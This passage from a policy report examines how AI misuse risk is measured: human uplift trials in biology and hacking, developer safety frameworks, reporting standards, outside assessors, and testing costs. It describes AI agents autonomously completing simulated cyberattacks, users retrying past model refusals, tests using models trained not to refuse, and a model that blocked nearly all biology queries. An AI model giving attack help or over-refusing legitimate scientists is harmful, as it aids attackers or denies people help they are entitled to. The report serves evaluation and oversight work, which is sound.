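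Time is a less obvious explanation for the weaker laboratory result. Laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, compared with 13 hours for the longest computer task, but they had to divide those hours among five tasks and repeat any work that failed. The choice of models probably explains even less, because both studies used models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards cannot explain the result, because Hong and colleagues had turned the filters off.

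The two findings are therefore compatible. Mid-2025 models gave novices a lot of knowledge, but the novices could turn only some of it into physical results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws a similar distinction between digital and physical tasks, and advises against comparing effect sizes across such different studies. AISI's fivefold figure, which is for writing protocols, also fits this pattern.

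A lack of hands-on skill may not always hold novices back. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. On the task where the models often gave wrong answers, part of the difficulty was computer analysis, and newer models may make fewer such errors. According to a later analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, laboratory trials understate the risk.

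### Trials in cyber security

Few public studies measure how much AI helps people to hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the main exception, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Researchers recruited 157 people, from novices to people with technical skills, and gave half of them access to AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps.

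Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the evidence that novices gain more is only suggestive.

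Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, but helped them less in carrying out the later steps. The early help matters because without it, a would-be attacker might give up in the first hour.

Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards on, and may understate how much an unrestricted model would help.

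RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer. Using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The human participants had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours. The person running the agent gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and otherwise only restarted it when it got stuck.

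The agents RAND tested were available in April 2026, and the human trial came out on 28 May. The trial found that novices could hardly ever complete the harder attacks, but by the time it was published, a publicly available product could already do so for them. The second study had no human comparison group, so it is a capability evaluation. But a human trial has much less to measure once the user only has to install a program and type an instruction. It would still help to know whether ordinary people can manage even that, and whether they could succeed against active defenders, who were absent from RAND's challenges.

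Other public studies add little. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed volunteers who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest, and it also tested autonomous agents on the same challenges. It was designed to study how people work with AI and did not randomly assign volunteers to use it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one student closely and surveyed 29 others.

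Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained the most and less skilled ones did worse. RAND found the reverse pattern, although the difference it found between novices and technical participants was uncertain. RAND's comparison is more trustworthy because it assigned participants to use AI or not, while teams that bring agents to a contest may differ from other teams in many ways.

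### What can go wrong in a trial

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about the problems they had faced in human uplift studies. The practitioners discussed 16 studies, six of them on biology, with a median of 110 participants. They did not expect three of the studies ever to be published, because of security or commercial secrecy. Only one practitioner worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about trials inside AI companies.

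One concern was that models change during a study. A practitioner planning a cyber trial had noticed a model refusing more requests after an unannounced update. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the researchers are no longer evaluating a single treatment. The comparison between groups remains fair if everyone switches at once, but the result then applies to more than one version of the model.

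Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This made the trial more realistic, because a real user would have switched too, but nobody can say how either model would have performed over the full eight weeks. Several practitioners wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. A standard could reasonably require this, since developers control the updates.

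The baseline is also changing. Search engines now include AI answers, so an "internet only" comparison group is increasingly artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search page without them. Letting the comparison group use everyday AI tools brings back the weakness of a post-AI baseline, which one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem.

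Participants in the comparison group may also cheat, which is much easier with a chatbot than with an experimental drug. Practitioners suggested supplying restricted laptops and letting people admit to violations afterwards without penalty. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

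Differences in participants' skill with AI are harder to deal with. Researchers can train participants first, or measure their skill and allow for it in the analysis, but many of Hong and colleagues' participants still did not show the models a picture after four hours of training. Luca Righetti, a senior author of that trial, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that such trials measure what the model can do together with how well people use it. People may get better at using a model after its release, even if the model never changes.

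A trial shows how well people do now, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well they might do over the years it remains available. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse the two. The same practitioner warned that a trial tests only one route to causing harm, so finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on other routes.

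Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Researchers can hide who had AI from the graders, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't offer participants a convincing placebo for a chatbot.

### Are novices the right people to study?

All the laboratory trials described here tested novices. Critics object that specialists will benefit first, since they know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already have the practical skills. By the time a trial shows that a novice can complete dangerous work, a model may have been helping specialists for a year or more.

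Past cases partly support the objection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop biological weapons, had members with graduate science degrees, and a senior researcher in the US biodefence programme was probably behind the 2001 letter attacks. The scientists in Anthropic's September report were not novices either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do.

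A common reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million (an invented figure) would attempt a mass killing if they could. A country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would probably include none. But this calculation assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to make the attempt, and it leaves out their greater chance of succeeding.

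Righetti gives a better reason for starting with novices, which is that experts disagreed about what novices could do even without AI. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial came out, a research group asked 77 people to predict them. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared the median predictions with what happened:

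| Who made the prediction | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups of forecasters could be due to chance. Their error also matters for expert red-teaming, in which specialists read a model's answers and judge how much those answers would help a novice. That judgment relies on the specialists' sense of what novices can already do, which was badly wrong here.

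Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters treated a novice trial as relevant to the risk, but as evidence about only part of it.

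Righetti's reply justifies running trials with novices, but not relying on them alone. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, which he expects to be considerably harder. Specialists are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. Until such trials exist, a standard should not let a developer use a weak result from novices to show that its model adds little to what a trained biologist can do.

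### How far models have moved on

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Newest model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | About three days, with two attempts | o1 | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for a task | Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy about 17% with AI, 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Up to 156 hours | Claude Opus 4.1 | All core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
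| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | 8 hours | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Easiest attack: 18 points more for novices with AI, 5 for technical participants |

None of these trials used a model released after August 2025. Some of the models were already old when the results appeared, and few participants used the newest ones for long. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

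The leading models of late 2026 are more than a year ahead of those used in the trials. The difference is clear in hacking, where agents from early 2026 could already complete attacks that almost everyone in RAND's trial had failed to complete, and GPT-6 Astra is even more capable.

In biology, models already outscored experts on the VCT when Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in the laboratory. VCT scores have risen since, but that doesn't show how much more a current model would help a novice there. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Those increases are modest, and the same forecasters had overestimated the models the first time. But forecasters have also tended to underestimate how quickly models would improve on automated tests, so they may have overcorrected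 in their laboratory forecasts.

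## What developers report about their own tests

The published trials all used models from 2025 or earlier, so evidence of how much a current model could help an attacker comes mainly from its developer. Developers publish *safety frameworks*, which are policies that set out what they will test for and how they will respond. They publish the results for a particular model in a *model report*, also called a model card or system card.

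Companies write most of these documents under voluntary commitments, so they are useful evidence of what such commitments achieve. The evidence is only observational, because nobody knows what the companies would have published without the commitments. So far, companies have published many documents under them, but these contain few promises that an outsider could check.

### Twelve frameworks scored

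At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had done so. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

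Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with much older ones. But a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Ten of the twelve companies explained reasonably well who decides whether to release a model, scoring at least 50% on this. They were much worse at explaining which test result would lead to which decision, and eight scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. They typically referred to "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Amazon's "material uplift" has the same problem.

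A few companies put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI specified thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None stated what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

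Companies' promises about testing varied widely. OpenAI scored 90% on explaining how it would bring out a model's full ability, while five companies scored zero. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, but seven companies scored 10% or less on stating how often they would test. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

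These scores measure what companies promise, and their practice may be better or worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. The researchers also could not tell whether a company's thresholds were sensible. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out. Google DeepMind replaced a fairly precise description of dangerous CBRN help with "uplift in reference scenarios". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors kept going, but it published its reasons at length, which lets outsiders judge whether the change is sensible.

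The twelve companies are also probably more cooperative than the average developer. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made it.

### How hard companies say they tried

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code of Practice's requirement on elicitation with what eight companies had reported about one model each.

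Anthropic gave the most detail. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported giving the model tools, revising instructions after studying its failures, and, in its CBRN tests, using versions trained not to refuse. OpenAI reported using similar versions of GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not say which tests used them. Google DeepMind reported allowing Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at hacking tasks. The Institute found nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

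Those five companies may have done work they did not describe. The Code requires a signatory to explain its elicitation to the AI Office, not to the public, so leaving it out of a public report is not necessarily a breach. But if one of them publishes a low score, readers can't tell whether the model or the testing was weak. This is especially worrying for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, which are open-weight models.

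### STREAM: what a report should contain

Suppose a developer concludes that its model is below expert level, and reports only that the model scored 45% on a biology test and experts scored 50%. If the test had 20 questions, the model was only one answer behind. If it refused to answer three questions, it might have outscored the experts by answering them. If the "experts" were students with ten minutes for each question, their score is weak evidence of how real specialists would do.

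*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would supply these missing details. Twenty-three experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies advised on its development. The standard has six parts and covers tests in which a model answers chemical or biological questions.

| Part | What the report must contain | What readers could not judge without it |
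|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat and ability tested, any results that would indicate or rule out danger, and a sample question and response | Whether the score matters |
| Questions and grading | The number and type of questions, how the developer set and checked the marking criteria, and how far graders agreed | Whether the marking was sound |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and the techniques used | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusals or weak testing |
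| Model's results | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether the score could be luck |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions, or another comparison with an explanation | What "expert level" means |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, predictions, time for review before release, and notable disagreements | Whether the evidence supports the decision |

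The last part, which is the most demanding, requires a developer to report what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it recorded this before the test. A developer that had not recorded it could see a high score and then explain why the score is not alarming. The developer must also report how long it had to interpret the results before release, which would reveal a rushed review.

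Publishing some details of these tests could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. If a suitable body has time to review the details, secrecy is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing.

STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet the standard by fully describing a poor test. Its first version gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, but these need good reporting just as much. McCaslin and colleagues point out that, for its Claude 4 report, Anthropic ran its own controlled trial of AI help with planning a biological attack, and that the result is less valuable if outsiders can't examine the method.

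Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. According to Gupta and colleagues, no report met all the criteria. Reed and co-authors had helped write STREAM, which was still new, and may have graded the reports strictly. But they chose three of the most detailed reports available, so a typical report was probably worse.

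### Comparing one company with another

Even a complete report may be hard to compare with a competitor's. In October 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, examined biological testing under the EU rules in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. It found that evaluations are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The tax example showed how the choice of baseline can make developers' own results difficult to compare. An outside group can compare many models by giving them the same test.

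GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting biological uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. These two would fix two of the weaknesses in the frameworks that SaferAI scored. Companies could adopt some recommendations now, but others depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code.

GovAI had made a similar proposal for safeguards in June. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends testing safeguards on shared benchmarks and reporting the results for each type of biological risk. Companies would also report how easily users can bypass the safeguards, how the model performs when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

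The figure for harmless requests matters because a developer could stop nearly all dangerous help by blocking biology altogether. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. This was cautious, but it also denied help to legitimate biologists.

GovAI wants separate results for each way a company offers a model, because the safeguards may differ. For example, a company may give vetted scientists a less restricted version. GovAI would pair such access with extra oversight. It would also have companies strengthen their safeguards as uplift rises, even if the model has not reached the next threshold. It also outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine several measures. A single level would be easy to write into a standard, but it could hide a serious weakness in one measure behind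 a good score on another.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's decisions in the second half of 2026 show how a developer gets from test results to a judgement. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

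Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated its threshold for new weapons between the two decisions. The change makes the two judgements harder to compare, though the new wording may be better.

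The next version followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from tests in which participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one of them in biology, and graders assessed their reports. In the biology scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

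These figures suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but they are based on opinions about what would have happened without it. Such opinions can be wrong, as Hong and colleagues' trial suggested. A comparison group working without the model would have given much stronger evidence.

The evidence against CB-2 was the weakness of the work. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. A model with these faults probably can't replace a rare expert, so Anthropic's decision seems reasonable.

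Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He asked what higher number would have put the model over the threshold, and doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. His first complaint is easier to fix. Anthropic could state before the next test that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing CB-2 unless the company gave a specific reason why not. Anthropic would still need to use judgement, but readers could see when it departed from its own rule.

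### Who can check

Outsiders can check a developer's judgement only if they can see the evidence behind it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning published after a model's release is too late to influence the decision to release it.

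Both arrangements go well beyond the commitments on outside evaluators in the twelve frameworks. But none of the four organisations specialises in biology, so they may be better able to check how a company controls its AI agents than whether a model has reached CB-2.

Developers already use biological specialists for some of their testing. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published its own reports on some of them. It follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and its own rules on independence and transparency. Its access limits what it can find. When its experts tested GPT-5.5, for example, the model refused some of their requests.

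The EU AI Office has legal powers that invited assessors lack. It can also see the full reports that signatories must submit under the Code, so it is better placed than anyone else to compare companies. It gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the AI Act. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

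Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The requests may therefore make companies keep better records, but won't help the public compare models unless the Office or the companies publish more than the Code requires.

The Office is also preparing its own biological tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop them as part of a consortium that also includes SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights, which worked with Amazon to define material uplift. If the Office gave every company's model the same tests, with equally strong elicitation, it could compare the models without relying on each developer's choice of method. The contract also gives some of the main critics of companies' testing a financial interest in how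 the EU does its own testing. The Office could reduce that conflict of interest by having scientists outside the consortium review the tests.

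## What the testing costs

Public figures for misuse testing range from tens of thousands of dollars for a small benchmark to a few million for a large human trial. A leading developer could afford either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a consultancy's estimate that a single training programme for a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Time and expertise in running good trials are harder to spare than money. There are no published figures for other drawbacks, such as help refused to honest biologists.

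### The price of a test

SecureBio, which builds benchmarks, roughly estimates that building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that a human trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it costs to build one, but the cost can still be significant if testers let the model use a lot of computing power.

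Luca Righetti, who helped run the eight-week laboratory trial, gives more exact figures in his essay for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, which fits SecureBio's range. LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost more than the trial, at $2.9 million.

Righetti concludes that money is less of an obstacle to trials than people assume. He adds that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so developers have to keep paying for new benchmarks. His comparison is a little too favorable to trials, because testers can run a benchmark on each new model for little extra money. He says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. But if participants can choose among several models, the trial produces one combined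 result. To get a separate result for each model, testers would need a separate group of people for each.

A trial that could settle the question would probably cost more than $1.9 million, because it would need several times as many participants to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success.

Smaller trials can be much cheaper. *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), a contract notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of, records a £210,281 (about $270,000) contract with Imperial College Projects. It was for a trial in which people with varying knowledge of biology did a laboratory task with help from internet search, an AI model or a human expert. Another notice, from DSIT (2025), records a £692,955 contract with RAND Europe for a series of human uplift studies on cyberattacks. That contract probably paid for at least part of the RAND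 trial described earlier, although the trial continued for about three months after the contract's end date.

The largest of these contracts, worth £5 million, pays the recruitment company Prolific to supply participants and an online platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's other effects on people (DSIT, 2025). An average uplift study would have 200 participants for about four hours each, or 800 hours in all, compared with up to 24,000 hours in Righetti's trial. The notice does not divide the money between the two kinds of study, but even if all of it went to uplift studies, the average would be about £250,000 each, excluding the cost of the scientists who design the studies and analyse the results.

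AISI also bought a set of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks for £400,000. Another AISI contract, worth £950,000, covers benchmark work, expert graders and support for uplift studies. Contract notices like these are firm evidence of what a government agreed to pay, but they leave out the cost of its own staff's time.

### The EU's budget

The European Commission planned to spend about €9 million on outside help with assessing general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives a total of €9.08 million across six lots. A July 2025 notice on the Romanian tender website licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives €9.33 million. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, lists €1.8 million for CBRN risks and €2 million for cyber offence in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025).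 His figures for the six lots add up to the newsletter's total. All of these are estimates from before the Commission chose the winners. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that leads the winning CBRN consortium, gave no contract value in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

The CBRN work is to last three years. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires risk-modelling workshops, new tests that only the Commission can see, regular briefings and, on demand, services such as red-teaming and uplift studies. If the AI Office examined ten models a year, €1.8 million would come to €60,000 per model, before paying for workshops or new tests. That would buy automated testing and perhaps some red-teaming. A single trial like Righetti's would use up nearly the whole amount.

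### What compliance costs a developer

There seems to be no official estimate of what the Code of Practice costs a signatory. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The paper also cites an estimate by Germany's statistical office of roughly $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year after that. But that estimate is for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing for weapons-related help.

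The closest figure comes from The Future Society, a think tank. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft rules would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $350,000 to $6.7 million for a $500 million model. The estimate covers every duty in the draft, not only testing, and predates the Code by more than a year. The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative.

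The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which allows another rough estimate of the cost. Five specialists working for 20 days at an assumed $1,500 each per day would cost $150,000, not counting computing power or outside evaluators.

Official figures for the US state laws are no more helpful to a developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 deals with costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, and lists several as unknown. For a separate proposed ballot measure, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a new commission overseeing frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover.

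| Cost item | Public figure | Source and date | Who pays | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a typical benchmark | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | SecureBio, 2026 | The builder and its funders | Rough range |
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million | METR, February 2026 | The builder and its funders | Outside estimate |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | METR, February 2026 | The builder and its funders | Second-hand figure |
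| Eight-week laboratory trial | $1.9 million | METR, February 2026 | Active Site's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum | Figure from an organiser |
| UK laboratory trial | £210,281 | DSIT, August 2024 | UK government | Contract value |
| UK cyber uplift studies | £692,955 | DSIT, January 2025 | UK government | Contract value |
| Participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 others | £5 million | DSIT, August 2025 | UK government | Contract value, with no split between the two kinds |
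| EU work on CBRN and cyber risks | €1.8 million and €2 million | SamuelK, July 2025 | European Commission | Tender estimates, second-hand |
| Complying with the draft AI Act | 0.07% to 1.34% of investment in a model | The Future Society, December 2023 | Developer | Unofficial and out of date |
| Testing under the final Code | No official figure found | | Developer | |
| Proposed California commission | Tens of millions of dollars a year | California Legislative Analyst's Office, January 2026 | Mostly the companies it would oversee | Official estimate for a proposal |

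### Time

AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to Righetti's essay for METR. Four new frontier models came out while his trial was running, or about one a fortnight. The trial took its organisers more than a year, because they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit the participants. The results came out about six months after the last laboratory session.

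An experienced team could work faster. If it needed only four weeks to recruit people and four to analyse the results, the whole trial would take 16 weeks. A team that started testing GPT-5.5 at the beginning of May 2026 would have finished in late August. By then OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company would have had a recent trial result when it released Astra, but for a model two versions older.

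An earlier draft of the US executive order might have allowed enough time for a trial of this kind. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the government's access window shrank from 90 days in that draft to 30 in the final order. If participants had already been recruited, 90 days would have been enough for eight weeks in a laboratory and about a month of analysis.

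However, the order is about hacking, and a hacking trial can be much shorter than a laboratory trial. RAND's participants worked for up to eight hours, and AISI planned uplift studies of about four hours. A team with volunteers on call could run a study like that within 30 days, even though that deadline rules out laboratory trials.

Delaying a release to wait for a trial's result could easily cost a developer more than the trial itself. No developer seems to have published the cost of such a delay. If a new model brought in an extra $10 million a week (an invented figure), an eight-week wait would cost $80 million, more than 40 times the price of Righetti's trial.

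Developers sometimes accept delays, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic wanted the six weeks to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks would still have been too short for the laboratory stage of Righetti's trial.

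Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is not feasible. In the METR essay he proposes running perhaps two a year, separately from any release, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. At the price of his own trial, this would cost $3.8 million a year, or $760,000 each if five companies shared it. A company could release a model based on its benchmark results and tighten the safeguards if a later trial showed this was necessary.

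This works only if the company can still change the safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The safeguards also have to exist already. Righetti notes that recent filters for CBRN requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a bad result before starting to build them would have to delay a release or leave its model without them for months.

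### People

Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations. His trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. They had to supply and supervise 153 volunteers and search hundreds of pages of chat records for bad advice from the models. Trials with specialists would be even harder to staff. Righetti had a reason to stress the shortage, since he wrote the essay partly to encourage job applications to Active Site.

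Other evidence suggests that he is right. The UK's laboratory trial and its £5 million recruitment contract each attracted only two bids. SecureBio holds contracts to develop biological tests for both the European and US governments. Specialists won the CBRN lot, although SamuelK complained that EU contracts on AI often go to consultants who know the paperwork but not the subject. The winning specialists also have other clients.

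The EU is still working out who counts as a qualified outside evaluator. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), the AI Office asked experts how independent these evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. While qualified evaluators are scarce, a standard that requires outside testing may mostly raise their fees, or lead more signatories to use the Code's exemption for companies that cannot find one.

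### Costs that appear on no invoice

Test results can be useful to attackers, since a detailed report might show which model helps most, or which parts of the work a model helps with most. SecureBio says that the closer a test is to a real threat, the more it reveals about risk and the stronger the case for keeping its questions private. If the questions are private, outsiders can't check whether the test is any good, although sharing it confidentially with auditors helps a little. Secrecy also costs money. The Commission wants its own private tests and the UK has bought its own benchmarks, so governments are probably paying more than once for similar work.

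Testing before release also means giving outsiders a model that the public does not have. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Anyone who stole one would have a more dangerous tool than the finished product. A human trial before release would also give dozens or hundreds of volunteers access.

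Executive Order 14409 provides some protection through terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Outsiders cannot tell how strong these protections are in practice. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

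When a test escapes its limits, outsiders bear some of the cost, as Hugging Face did after the break-in of July 2026. There seems to be no public estimate of what that break-in cost. The risk is greatest with automated tests of hacking agents, which otherwise look like the cheap option. Isolating the agents properly and paying people to watch them makes these tests more expensive.

Strict safeguards also stop some legitimate users from getting help. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a week, ten of them from someone planning harm, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the innocent ones. It would refuse about 10,000 innocent questions a week to stop at most ten dangerous ones. Security staff have the same problem, because someone trying to fix a software flaw may need to ask much the same thing as someone trying to exploit it. In an essay for METR, Righetti expects false refusals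 to matter more as models become more useful to scientists, and suggests that developers can reduce them by introducing filters early and learning from customers' complaints. He gives no figure for the harm to legitimate users, and nobody else seems to have published one.

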